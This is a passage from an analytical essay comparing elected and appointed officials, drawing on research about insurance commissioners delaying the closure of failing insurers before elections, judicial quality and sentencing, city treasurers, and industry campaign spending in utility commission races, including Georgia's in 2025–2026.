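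Comparing many such companies would remove most of the differences in fuel and management that complicate existing studies, but not differences in state law. It would show little about borrowing costs, because a company that sells bonds for its whole business pays the same interest rate in every state. If an elected commission in North Dakota led lenders to charge more, customers in Minnesota would help pay for it.

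## Do elections delay action against failing insurers?

Holding down utility prices is popular now but may prove costly later. Closing a failing insurer can be unpopular because it eliminates jobs and alarms customers, and the benefit is that a larger loss never happens. Halting the release of a dangerous AI model would have the same kind of benefit. Economists have studied whether insurance commissioners delay closing failing insurers until after an election, and whether elected commissioners do so more than appointed ones.

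### How a state closes an insurer

Each insurer files detailed accounts every year, and regulators calculate financial ratios from them to find companies in trouble. The commissioner of the insurer's home state takes the lead and can order an extra examination. If the company seems unable to pay its claims, the commissioner can take control of it, either to repair its finances or to liquidate it. When a liquidated insurer owes more than it owns, a guaranty fund pays many of the remaining claims with money it collects from healthy insurers. Those insurers pass part of the cost on to their customers through higher premiums, and part to taxpayers through cuts in the insurers' taxes.

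Suppose an insurer has $100 million in assets and owes $105 million in claims. If the commissioner closes it now, the guaranty fund has to cover a $5 million shortfall. If the commissioner waits ten months for an election to pass and the company loses $3 million a month, the shortfall grows to $35 million.

Commissioners have some reason to wait even when no election is near, because the home state gets most of an insurer's jobs, while every state where it does business shares the cost if it fails.

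### Fewer interventions before elections

In *Do elections delay regulatory action?*, Leverty and Grace (2018) followed about 3,200 American insurers that covered property and liability risks, such as house fires and car accidents, from 1989 to 2011. The period included 300 elections for commissioner, or for governor in states where the governor appoints the commissioner. In the year before an election, the chance that a commissioner would formally intervene in an insurer fell by 78 percent.

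The study compares states that elect their insurance commissioners in different years. California votes in midterm years and Washington in presidential years. When an election approaches in California, insurers in Washington help to show what would have happened without one, and two years later the roles reverse. Leverty and Grace also adjusted for each insurer's finances, lasting differences between states, and anything that affected the whole country in a given year. The law fixes election dates in advance, so a wave of failures cannot change when a state votes.

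Seasonal patterns could still distort the result, because insolvencies are most common early in the year, after insurers file their accounts, while elections are usually in November. In an earlier draft, Leverty and Grace (2013) checked this by randomly reassigning election calendars among states 1,000 times. Only about one in a hundred of these reassignments produced an effect even half as large as the one found with the real calendars.

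According to a Wisconsin School of Business press release, *Do Elections Delay Regulatory Action?* (2018), commissioners ordered about 44 percent fewer special examinations in the year before an election than in the year after, even though just as many insurers met the conditions for one. Insurance departments were not too busy to act, since the number of staff monitoring insurers' finances and the number of routine examinations did not change before elections. By not ordering an examination, a commissioner may also avoid learning of problems that would be hard to ignore.

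### Elected and appointed commissioners

Appointed commissioners also delayed, but by less. The published paper reports that the two groups differed only before elections, so the gap is unlikely to come from elected commissioners being less skilled or more lenient in general. Leverty and Grace's draft gives separate figures, with an overall fall of 71 percent instead of 78.

| | Elected commissioners | Appointed commissioners |
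|---|---|---|
| Interventions, 1990–2011 | 95 | 165 |
| In the year before an election | 16 | 41 |
| In the year after an election | 30 | 36 |
| In the six months before | 7 | 14 |
| In the six months after | 20 | 23 |
| Estimated fall in the chance of intervention in the year before an election | 84% | 63% |

The direction of the effect is easier to believe than its size, because the estimated falls are much larger than the counts suggest. If commissioners had spread the 260 interventions evenly over four-year terms, 65 would have come in the year before an election, and the actual number was 57. If 57 was what remained after a 71 percent fall, commissioners would otherwise have intervened almost 200 times in those years, about as often as in all the other years together. Insurers would have had to be in far worse condition before elections than at other times, but the published paper found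 no electoral cycle in the number of insurers weak enough to qualify for a special examination.

The evidence of delay is also more convincing for elected commissioners. They intervened 16 times in the year before an election, when an even spread would give 24. Appointed commissioners intervened 41 times, exactly as many as an even spread would give. They acted less often in the six months before the vote than in the six months after it, but that gap is small enough to be chance. The evidence that appointed commissioners held back for a whole year comes entirely from the statistical adjustments.

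An appointed commissioner has reasons to wait until after an election to close a failing insurer, even if the governor doesn't ask for a delay. Many appointed commissioners have no protection from dismissal, and a new governor may want to replace them. Closing a large insurer in September gives the governor's opponent something to campaign on, and the commissioner may lose the job if the governor loses in November.

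If this explanation is right, appointed commissioners should wait mainly when the governor might lose. In the draft, Leverty and Grace tested this by looking at the closest fifth of elections, those won by about 4.8 percentage points or less. The chance that an appointed commissioner would intervene fell by 87 percent before these elections and by 34 percent before others. The 34 percent drop is statistically weak, and in the published paper they conclude that appointed commissioners do not delay when the governor is likely to win. The test is imperfect because commissioners had to guess how close a race would be, while Leverty and Grace used the final result.

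Elected commissioners delayed action before both safe and close elections. Issue bundling may explain why they differed from appointed commissioners. A failed insurer is one issue among many in a governor's race, so it matters only if the race is tight, but it may be the only thing voters have ever heard about an elected insurance commissioner. In Besley and Coate's model, a separate election helps consumers by focusing votes on regulation. Here that focus may discourage a commissioner from closing an insurer even when closure would save consumers money, because voters see the closure but not the loss it prevented. Maskin and Tirole expect officials to pander on this kind of decision.

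### A rule that forces action

A law that took effect in 1994, and that every state adopted, reduced commissioners' freedom to delay action. It sets the capital an insurer should hold based on the risks it takes. A commissioner may take control of an insurer that holds between 70 and 100 percent of that amount, and must take control of one that holds less than 70 percent.

Before the law, the draft's estimated falls were 88 percent for elected commissioners and 94 percent for appointed ones, so appointment did not prevent delay. Afterwards, the fall among appointed commissioners was no longer statistically significant, while elected commissioners showed no clear improvement. Leverty and Grace conclude that such rules work better when the regulator is not a politician. Their results do not fully support this, because the estimate for elected commissioners is so imprecise that they could have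 improved just as much. The result for both groups together is firmer. The fall shrank from 93 to 49 percent, which suggests that a legal duty to act can remove much of the delay.

### What the delay costs

The draft estimated the cost of waiting by looking at insurers whose finances already looked dangerous before an election but whose commissioners intervened only afterwards. Their failures cost guaranty funds an extra 36 to 40 cents for each dollar of assets the insurer had. For an average failed insurer, with $92 million in assets, the lower figure adds $33 million and raises the cost of failure by about two-thirds. The final version put the extra cost at 40 to 48 cents, according to the Wisconsin School of Business.

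In the draft, the extra cost was statistically significant only where voters elected the commissioner, but the difference in extra cost between elected and appointed commissioners was not significant. The published paper calls the evidence on cost suggestive, which seems right. Commissioners may have postponed the most complicated cases, which would have been expensive anyway.

### Car insurance and commissioners' ambitions

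Many commissioners also approve premiums, and Besley and Coate's model predicts that elected commissioners will hold premiums down. Grace and Phillips (2008), in *Regulator performance, regulatory environment and outcomes*, found the opposite for car insurance between 1985 and 2002. They compared premiums with insurers' losses to get a rough price for each dollar of cover. On average, drivers paid about the same in states where the commissioner had to approve premiums as in those that left prices to competition. But they paid more where the approving commissioner was elected, and also where the commissioner later sought higher office.

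Political ambition could explain both results. A commissioner who hopes to become governor needs campaign money, and insurers have more reason than individual drivers to provide it. The hope is realistic, as Kathleen Sebelius, the elected insurance commissioner of Kansas, showed when she won the governorship in 2002 by 53 percent to 45, according to PropertyCasualty360's *Elections Change Face Of State Regulation* (2002).

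Prices were only mildly higher under commissioners who went on to work for insurers, and no different under those who moved to another state job. Grace and Phillips also found some evidence that commissioners who called themselves consumer advocates reduced prices, so election does not commit a commissioner to siding with either insurers or consumers. Their study has the same weakness as the state comparisons of electricity prices. A higher price for each dollar of cover may also help keep insurers solvent.

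Commissioners' career plans could also affect solvency decisions. *The Revolving Door and Insurance Solvency Regulation* (2022) points out that commissioners have a lot of personal discretion over these decisions, and that anecdotes suggest the prospect of an industry job affects how they use that discretion.

### Proposition 103

California is a rare example of a state that switched from appointing its commissioner to electing one. Voters made the change in 1988 by passing Proposition 103, a ballot measure. The measure also limited what insurers could charge for car, home and casualty insurance, according to The San Diego Union-Tribune's *State's top insurance regulator faces new accusation of favoring insurers over ratepayers*. Those limits would have been an obvious explanation for any fall in the insurers' value.

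Fields, Klein and Sfiridis (1997), in *A Market Based Evaluation of the Election versus Appointment of Regulatory Commissioners*, avoided this problem by studying life insurers, for which the main change was that voters would now choose their regulator. The market value of life insurers doing business in California fell significantly around the time the measure passed.

Besley took this as evidence that elected commissioners are more favourable to consumers. Fields and colleagues concluded more cautiously that investors expected lower profits, greater risk or both. The vote also showed that Californians were willing to regulate insurers by ballot, and investors may have feared that voters would regulate life insurance next.

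Share prices reflect investors' expectations, which may differ from what elected commissioners later did. Chuck Quackenbush, who held the elected post in the 1990s, resigned in 2000 after using insurers' donations to promote his political career.

### Price increases and insurers that leave

Long-term care insurance allows a closer comparison, because insurers often send the same request for a price increase to several states at once. These policies pay for nursing homes or help at home, often decades after the customer begins paying. Insurers set many of the original premiums too low because they expected higher interest rates and expected more customers to die or stop paying before they needed care. They need each state's approval to raise premiums.

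*The Effect of Political Frictions on the Pricing and Supply of Insurance* (Liu and Liu, 2024) compares requests that the same insurer made for the same policy at the same time in different states. Regulators were 13 percent more likely to approve the request after an election year, and they granted 4 percent more of the amount requested.

An earlier draft, Liu and Liu (2020), *The Effect of Political Frictions on Long-term Care Insurance*, separates elected commissioners from appointed ones. For each extra year until the next election, the chance of approval rose by 1.9 percentage points under elected commissioners and 1.5 points under appointed ones. Only the first figure is statistically significant, but the gap between them is much smaller than the uncertainty in either, so there is little sign that the selection method matters. Party mattered more than timing, since approval was 8 points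 less likely under Democrats and about 5.5 points less likely in the year before an election than in the year after.

Refusing an increase can lead an insurer to leave the market. Liu and Liu found that when regulators granted an insurer much less of its request than usual (one standard deviation less), it was 20 percent more likely to leave the next year. More than 100 companies once sold these policies, but just over 30 still did in 2020. Genworth, one of the largest, suspended sales in Hawaii, Massachusetts, New Hampshire and Vermont, none of which elects its commissioner. It said it would consider doing the same in other states where it could not get satisfactory increases.

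Elections are probably not the main reason insurers left. A dissertation, *The Economic Effects of the Provision and Regulation of Long-Term Care Insurance*, found that unpredictable costs limited the supply of policies more than election pressure did. But refused rate increases left insurers with persistently lower cash reserves, so a commissioner who refuses a justified increase before an election may make it more likely that a successor has to close the company.

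### The election or its timing?

Elections seem to delay unpopular decisions but speed up popular ones. Miller, Witko and Woods (2018), in *How the Unorganized Mass Public (Sometimes) Gets Represented in Regulatory Politics*, studied how state regulators responded to natural disasters. Elected regulators close to an election were more likely to act in consumers' favour, even at a cost to industry. After a hurricane, thousands of voters are waiting for insurers to pay, whereas few people know that an insurer is failing until the commissioner announces it.

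The evidence is less clear on whether commissioners delay because voters elect them or because any election that could cost them their job is near. The larger fall among elected commissioners supports the first explanation. The long-term care results fit the second, as does the finding that appointed commissioners delayed about as much before close governors' races as elected ones did in general. Leverty and Grace also cite research showing that regulators intervened in fewer failing American banks before governors' elections. That effect was less than half as large, perhaps because federal officials, whom governors cannot dismiss, share the supervision of banks. On balance, a nearby election seems to be the basic cause, and the selection method determines whose election matters and how safe it has to be before a commissioner will act.

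The existing data cannot settle the question. Leverty and Grace's draft counts Florida as electing its commissioner throughout the period, but according to Liu and Liu, the state switched to appointment in 2003. Correcting this would improve the comparison and allow a before-and-after test in a large state.

Comparing appointed commissioners with one another would help more. If fear of dismissal causes the delay, delays should be shorter where a governor cannot easily remove the commissioner. New Mexico and Virginia would be natural places to test this, because a multi-member commission appoints the insurance commissioner there, according to Ballotpedia's *Insurance Commissioner*. But the 260 interventions in the draft average about five per state over more than two decades, so two states would provide only about ten cases.

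If only the elected commissioners who are running again delay action against failing insurers, the cause is their own re-election. Leverty and Grace adjusted for term limits and incumbency, but their draft does not report whether the delay was shorter for commissioners who could not run again.

All these tests would be more convincing if they used insurance departments' internal records, which could show when examiners first recommended taking control of a company and how long the commissioner then waited. Researchers now have to infer a delay from the number of interventions and insurers' published accounts.

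## Are elected officials less competent?

Elected insurance commissioners differed from appointed ones only before elections, which suggests that voters had not chosen less skilled people. That evidence is indirect, however, and a direct test would require grading officials' work. Few regulators leave a record that outsiders can grade, but high court judges explain their decisions in written opinions, and other judges later cite the opinions they find useful.

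### Citations as a measure of quality

Citations from other states are better evidence that a state high court opinion's reasoning was helpful, because judges there are free to ignore it. Courts must follow the decisions of their own state's high court, so a citation from inside the state may show only that the judge had no choice.

Even these citations are an imperfect measure of quality, partly because they depend on the subject of the case. *Professionals or Politicians* (Choi, Gulati and Posner, 2007) found that courts elsewhere cited opinions on commercial disputes and injuries more often than opinions on the death penalty or government agencies. An opinion can also be influential and wrong, and citations don't measure whether a judge treated the people in a case fairly.

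Ash and MacLeod (2016), in *Reducing Partisanship in Judicial Elections Can Improve Judge Quality*, compared the measure with bar associations' ratings of judges. Judges with better ratings also had more citations per opinion, but they did not write significantly more. The comparison covers few judges, and the ratings may match the citations only because lawyers and judges admire the same style of writing. Still, the same judges tended to rank high on their court year after year, which would be unlikely if citations were mostly luck.

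### More opinions or better ones

Choi and colleagues studied the 408 judges who sat on state high courts from 1998 to 2000, expecting appointed judges to be better. The table shows yearly averages for each judge. A majority opinion gives the court's decision, and a dissent explains why a judge disagrees with it. The total also includes concurrences, in which a judge accepts the result for different reasons.

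| How the state chose judges | All opinions | Majority opinions | Dissents | Outside citations per majority opinion | Total outside citations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partisan election | 31.3 | 19.4 | 8.0 | 0.57 | 11.3 |
| Nonpartisan election | 27.5 | 17.9 | 6.9 | 0.71 | 11.3 |
| Merit selection | 23.6 | 18.1 | 3.7 | 0.77 | 14.0 |
| Other appointment | 20.9 | 16.7 | 3.0 | 0.87 | 15.0 |

Appointed judges wrote opinions that other courts cited more, but elected judges wrote more opinions. Choi and colleagues concluded that the extra quantity made up for the lower quality. However, appointed judges have the higher totals in the last column. Elected judges move ahead only after statistical adjustments for differences such as the state's population and judges' pay and experience.

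The extra opinions are also worth less than they seem, because most of them don't decide cases. Judges who won partisan elections wrote 10.4 more opinions a year than appointed judges, but only 2.7 of those were majority opinions. The rest were dissents and concurrences.

The case for appointed judges also has a weakness. The appointed group covers only the twelve states where governors or legislatures appoint judges without a merit plan, and eight of those states are in the Northeast. After the adjustments, merit-selected judges had no more citations per opinion than elected ones. The twelve states' lead might therefore come from something else they have in common, as cheap hydropower might explain low electricity prices in states that elect their utility commissioners.

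Choi and colleagues measured independence by how often judges wrote against fellow judges from their own party. Suppose half of the majority opinions written by a Republican judge's colleagues came from Democrats. If 20 of that judge's 30 written disagreements are with Democrats, the score is 1/2 − 2/3, or −1/6, where a negative score means siding with one's own party. The average score was slightly negative under every selection method, and appointed judges did not score significantly better than elected ones. However, the score only measures independence from a party, so a judge could score well and still be afraid of voters.

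Any gap between elected and appointed officials could have two explanations. Elections may pick different people (a selection effect), or they may change how the same people behave in office (an incentive effect). Elected judges would plausibly have an incentive to write many opinions, because voters can count opinions more easily than they can assess their quality. One Texas appeals judge published a table of output during a re-election campaign.

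Choi and colleagues nevertheless favour selection as the explanation. Elected judges did not write significantly more in election years, and they wrote less in states where the parties were closely matched. They also had different backgrounds from appointed judges. Two-thirds of the judges in states with partisan elections had donated to political candidates, compared with 14 percent of appointed judges. On average, their law schools ranked about 63rd in the country, compared with 32nd for appointed judges.

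### Colleagues chosen under different rules

Ash and MacLeod isolated the effect of selection by comparing judges who sat on the same court in the same year. They used opinions from 1947 to 1994, when many states changed how they chose judges. Kansas, for example, replaced partisan elections with merit selection at the end of the 1950s. For years afterwards, judges chosen under the old rules worked beside judges chosen under the new ones. They all faced the same rules for keeping their jobs, so a difference in their work should reflect the kind of judge each system selected.

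Seven states in the study moved from partisan elections to merit selection. The merit-selected judges ranked higher than their colleagues on citations per opinion, by nearly one place on a nine-member court. Judges chosen in partisan elections received about 6 percent fewer citations per opinion.

The new judges had less experience and might have received more important cases, but neither seems to explain the result. The result held after adjusting for experience and was slightly larger in states that assign cases by lottery or rotation. The merit-selected judges also wrote about as much as their colleagues, so the quality of their work did not come from writing less. The results were less stable in a year-by-year version of the test, where some citation measures fell as well as rose after the reforms.

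In the three states that moved from partisan to nonpartisan elections, the improvement was about the same size but less certain. The new judges received more cases, and more important ones, than their colleagues. In states that assign cases at random, the improvement was smaller and no longer statistically significant.

Five states switched from nonpartisan elections to merit selection without any measurable gain. This is weak evidence that the two methods are equally good, because the estimate is imprecise. On a nine-member court, the estimate is consistent with merit-selected judges ranking anywhere from three places lower than their colleagues to nearly two places higher.

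If the two methods do perform equally well, party labels may do more harm than elections themselves. In *Elections and the Quality of Public Officials*, Lim and Snyder (2014) studied judicial elections in 39 states between 1990 and 2010, mostly for trial courts. They measured candidates' quality by the ratings of lawyers' associations and state commissions. Quality had little effect on the vote in partisan general elections, but a substantial effect in nonpartisan elections and party primaries. In retention elections, better judges won more votes, but the difference was rarely large enough to unseat a weak judge.

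A party label gives voters an easy way to choose and less reason to learn about the candidates. Without the label, some people skip the race. Among people who voted for the top office on the ballot, 83 percent also voted for judges in partisan elections, but only 76 percent did in nonpartisan ones. Those who skip probably know the least about the candidates.

The same reasoning applies to utility commissioners, whose elections are all partisan. In a state dominated by one party, voters' best chance to reject a weak candidate is that party's primary, which few people may follow.

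Governors fill many seats that fall vacant between elections, and Ash and MacLeod counted those appointees as products of the electoral system. Their results therefore compare merit selection with partisan election systems as states actually ran them, including many appointments.

### Estimating mistakes from votes

A court may decide a case wrongly and still write a widely cited opinion. In *To elect or to appoint?*, Iaryczower, Lewis and Shum (2013) tried to estimate how often high courts make mistakes. They used 5,958 criminal cases from 1995 to 1998 in which the court had to uphold or overturn a lower court's decision.

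Nobody can look up the right answer to these cases, so they inferred it from how the judges voted. Their model assumes that the law supports one answer in each case and that each judge receives an imperfect clue to it. If the clues are good, the judges will usually agree. In the model, a judge who almost always votes to overturn is biased, while one who votes both ways but is often in the minority has poor information.

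By this measure, judges who never face voters had information about 39 percent better than that of elected judges and 33 percent better than that of appointed judges who face retention elections. The average figures imply that elected judges and those who face retention elections vote the wrong way in about 9 percent of cases, compared with 6 percent for judges appointed for life and 4 percent for those whom politicians can reappoint.

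Whole courts make far fewer mistakes than single judges. If seven judges each have a 10 percent chance of being wrong, and their errors are unrelated, a majority will be wrong about 0.3 percent of the time. Iaryczower and colleagues estimate error rates of 0.3 percent for elected courts, 0.5 percent for courts with retention elections and 0.1 percent for courts that never face voters. By these estimates, switching from elections to appointment with no retention vote would prevent about two wrong rulings in every thousand.

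The model's weak point is its assumption that judges' errors are unrelated. Suppose six of the seven judges copy the seventh. The court is then wrong 10 percent of the time but always unanimous, and under the model, its agreement would count as evidence of excellent information. Appointed courts were unanimous in more than 80 percent of cases and elected courts in 69 percent. Appointed judges may agree more often because they understand the law better, or because they are more reluctant to contradict a colleague.

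The estimates also imply that judges vote to overturn about two-thirds of the time, but only 36 percent of the votes in the data were to overturn. Some of this mismatch may arise because the estimates describe a typical case in each state instead of the actual mix of cases. Even so, the exact error rates deserve little weight.

These studies disagree mainly because they count different behaviour as competence. Judges who won partisan elections wrote more than twice as many dissents as appointed judges. Choi and colleagues count those dissents as output and possibly as a sign of independence, whereas in Iaryczower and colleagues' model, frequent disagreement is a sign that judges are getting cases wrong.

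The studies also compare different groups. Ash and MacLeod left out states where governors or legislatures appoint judges without a merit plan, because too few states had switched to or from those methods. Judges in those states did best in the other two studies. The studies also seem to conflict on merit selection. Ash and MacLeod found that it produced better judges than partisan elections, but Iaryczower and colleagues found the highest error rate in courts with retention elections, most of which use merit selection. States that adopted merit selection may have had weaker courts to begin with. Only Ash and MacLeod's method removes that problem, so theirs is the best evidence on what happens when a state gives up partisan elections.

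### Sentencing before elections

Trial courts are a better place to look for incentive effects because most assign criminal cases to judges at random, and each judge sentences many similar defendants at different points in a term.

Epstein (2013) reviews several such studies in *The Assault on the Assaulters of Judicial Elections*. Gregory Huber and Sanford Gordon examined more than 22,000 sentences in Pennsylvania, where trial judges face retention elections, and found that judges became harsher as the vote approached. They attribute at least 1,818 to 2,705 years of imprisonment to this effect, or roughly one to one and a half months per sentence. They argue that judges do this because voters are more likely to hear about a sentence that was too light than one that was too heavy.

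Carlos Berdejó and Noam Yuchtman found the same pattern in 294,349 sentences by 265 judges in Washington state, where trial judges run in nonpartisan elections. Departures above the state's sentencing guidelines rose by 50 percent between the start and the end of the electoral cycle. Judges about to retire showed no such rise, although the same judges had become harsher before their earlier elections. This is strong evidence of an incentive effect, because the only difference was that they no longer faced another election.

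In Kansas, trial judges run in partisan elections in 14 districts, while in 17 others they are appointed and then face retention elections. Gordon and Huber matched similar cases from the two kinds of district. When an election was near, judges in the partisan districts were 7.1 percent more likely to send a convicted person to prison, and their prison sentences were 6.3 months longer. Gordon (2024) notes that the two groups differed little at the beginning of judges' terms. If partisan elections had simply selected harsher people, the difference should have appeared then too.

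Claire Lim also studied sentencing in Kansas. She found that the harshness of sentences closely followed the politics of a district's voters when judges were elected, but not when they were appointed. Elected judges were more lenient in liberal districts, so elections do not always lead to longer sentences.

Whether this is bias or accountability depends partly on what voters are entitled to decide. The law gives judges some discretion over sentences, and people who live with the consequences have a reasonable claim to influence how judges use it. North Carolina provides good evidence of accountability. It stopped electing its main trial judges statewide in 1996 and let each district elect its own. According to Gordon, the same judges then became relatively more lenient in liberal districts and harsher in conservative ones.

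However, accountability cannot justify harsher sentences before elections. Voters' views on burglary do not change because a judge has six months left in a term, so a judge who faithfully represented them would be equally harsh throughout. Two people who commit the same crime can receive different sentences because of the date of the hearing. Gordon points out that somebody who thinks judges are too lenient could solve this problem by holding elections more often, but that would only help if voters' wishes were a good guide to the right sentence.

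Another study of Kansas found that the extra punishment before elections fell entirely on Black defendants, according to Gordon. Accountability to voters cannot justify that result. Elections make judges more accountable by bringing sentences closer to local opinion, but they also introduce bias by making similar defendants' sentences depend on how close the next election is and, in Kansas at least, on race.

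These studies help explain why Choi and colleagues found elected judges no less independent. Choi and colleagues' measure could not detect judges who were willing to disagree with party colleagues but afraid to disagree with the public. One Louisiana high court justice who personally opposed the death penalty told the political scientist Melinda Gann Hall that he did not dissent when his colleagues upheld a death sentence, because he expected voters to punish him for dissenting. This is close to what Maskin and Tirole call pandering.

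Appointed judges can also have people to please. Epstein, with William Landes and Richard Posner, found that federal appeals judges with a realistic hope of promotion to the Supreme Court were harsher on criminal defendants than other appeals judges. A reputation for being soft on crime could hurt their chances of promotion. Fear of losing office can't explain the difference, because federal judges have jobs for life.

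### Treasurers and other technical officials

A city treasurer's job is closer to a regulator's in that it depends on financial skill that few voters can assess. Alexander Whalley studied 352 California cities, some with elected treasurers and some with appointed ones. Chicago Policy Review's *IOU* (2014) reports his estimate that appointing the treasurer reduces a city's cost of borrowing by 19 to 31 percent. Cities can switch methods by referendum, and he used those votes to help separate the effect of appointment from other differences between cities.

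For a city that pays $1 million a year to borrow, the saving would be $190,000 to $310,000. If all of it came from a lower interest rate, a city paying 5 percent would instead pay about 3.5 to 4 percent. This gap is much larger than any that researchers have found in the quality of judges' opinions.

The result fits Alesina and Tabellini's prediction that appointees do best on technical tasks where ability matters more than effort. Borrowing cheaply also suits appointees because people in the city have little reason to disagree about the goal. Nobody there benefits from paying lenders more than necessary, whereas a utility commissioner who lowers households' bills may raise factories' bills or discourage investment.

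Whalley's estimate does not show whether selection or incentives produced the saving. Appointed treasurers may know more about finance, or they may time and structure loans differently because they have no campaign to run. If knowledge is the cause, a city could keep its elections and require candidates to have financial training, but that requirement would achieve little if campaigns are the cause.

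There is less evidence on utility commissioners' skills. Costello complained that many of New Mexico's elected commissioners were unqualified, but that is only one state, and a commissioner without a relevant degree may still make good decisions with help from capable staff. A study more like the research on judges would grade commissioners' written orders. Researchers could check how often courts overturned them, or how accurate a commission's forecasts of demand and costs were. Both measures would need adjusting for difficulty, because companies are more likely to appeal an order that costs them money.

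### How much is selection and how much is incentives

Selection seems to explain the gap in the quality of judges' written work. Ash and MacLeod found the gap among colleagues who faced the same rules for staying in office, so incentives could not have caused it. The gap is modest, and it is clearer between partisan elections and merit selection than between elections in general and appointment.

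Incentives explain most of the change in sentencing before elections. The change disappeared when judges were about to retire, and in Kansas it emerged during the term. Leverty and Grace's results for insurance commissioners fit this pattern.

The two effects overlap somewhat, because a job's conditions influence who wants it. Ash and MacLeod acknowledge that merit selection may attract better candidates partly because the jobs are more secure. High court judges served about seven years on average in states with contested elections and nine or ten elsewhere, according to figures that Choi and colleagues used. A successful lawyer may be unwilling to give up a practice for a post that could end at the next election. Job security could therefore explain some of what looks like better selection by experts.

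Removing party labels from the ballot might improve who wins, but it would not stop officials from changing their behaviour before the next vote. Washington's trial judges run without party labels and still became harsher before elections. A single long term would address that problem more directly. Gordon notes that in 2003 an American Bar Association commission recommended appointing judges for a single term of 15 years or until a fixed retirement age. A state could also let voters elect an official for one such term. The behaviour of retiring judges in Washington suggests that the official would not react to the electoral calendar. But voters would have to choose well the first time, because they would lose the threat of removal that seems to have brought North Carolina's judges closer to local opinion.

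## How industry gains influence under each method

Changing how a state chooses its regulators often removes one way for industry to gain influence but leaves another. Companies can help fund campaigns where regulators are elected and lobby the governor where they are appointed. Under either method, regulators may hope to work for the industry later. A regulator who serves a single long term has no campaign to fund but will probably need another job when the term ends.

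### Paying for commissioners' campaigns

Floodlight's *Utility regulators take millions from industries they oversee. What could go wrong?* added up donations of $250 or more to the 54 utility commissioners elected in nine states in the decade to 2023. Electric utilities, fossil fuel companies and related interests gave $13.5 million, about 35 percent of the total. The renewable energy industry gave 13 percent. The utility and fossil fuel share was almost 55 percent in Alabama and 12 percent in Mississippi.

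Those donations average $250,000 per commissioner, which is small compared with what a commission controls. At that rate, helping to elect three of five commissioners would cost $750,000. For the hypothetical utility, an extra quarter of a percentage point in shareholders' returns is worth $1.25 million a year, or $7.5 million over a six-year term.

Alabama, Georgia and Mississippi bar utilities from donating directly to commissioners' campaigns. In all three, Floodlight found that contractors, lawyers and political committees close to the utilities gave money instead.

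Companies can also hide their spending. In 2014, the parent company of Arizona Public Service, the state's largest electric utility, gave $10.7 million to political groups but didn't admit it until 2019. The money helped elect two commissioners, who later voted to cut incentives for rooftop solar panels, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The revolving door at public utilities commissions?* In 2016, the utility openly gave almost $4.2 million more to a committee that spent it on the company's preferred candidates.

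Secrecy matters because voters can punish a candidate for taking a utility's money only if they know about it. Mariel Nanasi, who runs a renewable energy group in New Mexico, told Floodlight that she preferred the state's old elected commission for this reason. The main utility had spent hundreds of thousands of dollars on its favoured candidates, but they lost in later races because the spending became public.

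It is harder to show that donations change commissioners' decisions. Elected commissioners served 7.4 years on average, and 9.2 years in states where utilities and fossil fuel interests supplied at least 30 percent of donations, but this may be because donors prefer incumbents who are likely to win. Bob Anthony, an Oklahoma commissioner, received 65 percent of his donations from these interests and still often cast the only vote against policies that he thought made customers pay for utilities' mistakes.

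### Donations to judges

Judges' votes allow a better test, because researchers can match many rulings to donations. Joanna Shepherd did this for more than 2,000 state high court decisions in business cases from 2010 to 2012 in *Justice at Risk* (2013). She estimated that a justice who received half of their donations from business groups would vote for the business side almost two-thirds of the time.

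Michael Kang and Shepherd's *Free to Judge* (2023) found that judges' votes followed their donors' interests less closely when the judges were near compulsory retirement age and could not run again. Retirement should have made no difference if business groups were only giving to judges who already agreed with them. Kang and Shepherd's earlier study, *The Partisan Price of Justice* (2011), found a link between business donations and judges' votes where judges ran in partisan elections, but not where they ran in nonpartisan ones. Elections for utility commissions are all partisan, so donations may influence commissioners too.

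### Georgia in 2025 and 2026

Georgia shows what can happen when voters start paying attention to a utility commission. A lawsuit alleging discrimination against voters had stopped the state from electing commissioners after 2020. In roughly three years, the five commissioners, all Republicans, approved six rate increases for Georgia Power, which together added an average of $43 to a household's monthly bill.

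In November 2025 two Democrats, Peter Hubbard and Alicia Johnson, campaigned on lower bills and beat two Republican incumbents on Georgia's utility board. They won 22 counties that Donald Trump had carried a year earlier (Skibell, 2026, *How Georgia supercharged sleepy utility board elections*). The political committee of Georgia Conservation Voters, an environmental group, spent $2.3 million on the race. Its national affiliates added $1 million, and the Democratic National Committee raised $100,000. Fortune (2025) reported that Governor Brian Kemp and other Republicans promised to spend millions supporting the incumbents.

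Two seats were on the ballot again in November 2026, including Hubbard's, because the 2025 win was for a one-year term. Hubbard beat the same Republican, Fitz Johnson, a second time. Shelia Edwards, another Democrat, beat Josh Tolbert, an engineer, for an open seat, which gave the Democrats their majority. Outside groups spent more than $5 million (Swartz, 2026, *Georgia Democrats take PSC majority, setting up power bill fights*). Pro-industry groups spent more than $3 million supporting Tolbert, while climate groups raised more than $2 million for the Democrats.

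Voters could not find out who had paid for most of Tolbert's support. Swartz and Wickert (2026) report in *Outside groups are spending millions to back GOP candidate for Georgia PSC* that a group called Powering Georgia's Future had spent $2.5 million by late October. Its only backer was Competence Matters, a non-profit formed in July that does not have to name its donors. The advertisements argued that the job needed somebody with technical expertise instead of a politician. An industry-aligned group was therefore using the usual argument for appointing experts to win an election.

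Organised interests also backed the Democrats. Georgia Conservation Voters' political arm spent more than $1.3 million on the 2026 races, with help from climate groups outside the state, and its message was that bills were too high (Swartz, 2026, *Georgia green group's effort in PSC election boosted by outside climate groups*). Donors who care most about the climate were therefore paying for a campaign about bills, so even an election for a single post bundles several issues together. Protecting the climate and lowering bills may conflict, for example if the cleanest way to meet new demand is not the cheapest.

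Data centres made electricity bills a bigger issue. In December 2025, a month after the Republicans' first defeat, the commission approved a 10,000-megawatt expansion to supply data centres, at an estimated cost of $60 billion. Opponents fear that households will eventually pay for part of it. Georgia Power has promised that the commission's rules will make data centres cover their own costs. In February 2026 the three Republicans outvoted the two Democrats, and the commission declined to reconsider the expansion.

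In the summer of 2025, just before the first election, the commission froze Georgia Power's basic rates for three years. The freeze before the vote and the expensive approval after it resemble the delays researchers found among insurance commissioners, although a single case could easily be coincidence. The freeze may have been meant to help the incumbents, but they lost.

### Arizona, Alabama and Louisiana

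Georgia was one of nine states with utility commission seats on the ballot in 2026. Outside groups spent millions of dollars on these races nationally, and Democrats won some of them in Republican states, according to *Blue Wave Trickled Down to Little-Known Utility Commissions* (Krugman, 2026).

Democrats won two of the five seats on the Arizona Corporation Commission, after losing in 2022 and 2024, but Republicans kept control. Over the previous five years, bills had risen 52 percent at Arizona Public Service and 10 percent at Tucson Electric Power, according to Heatmap News' *Democrats Just Regained a Say in Arizona’s Power Bills* (2026).

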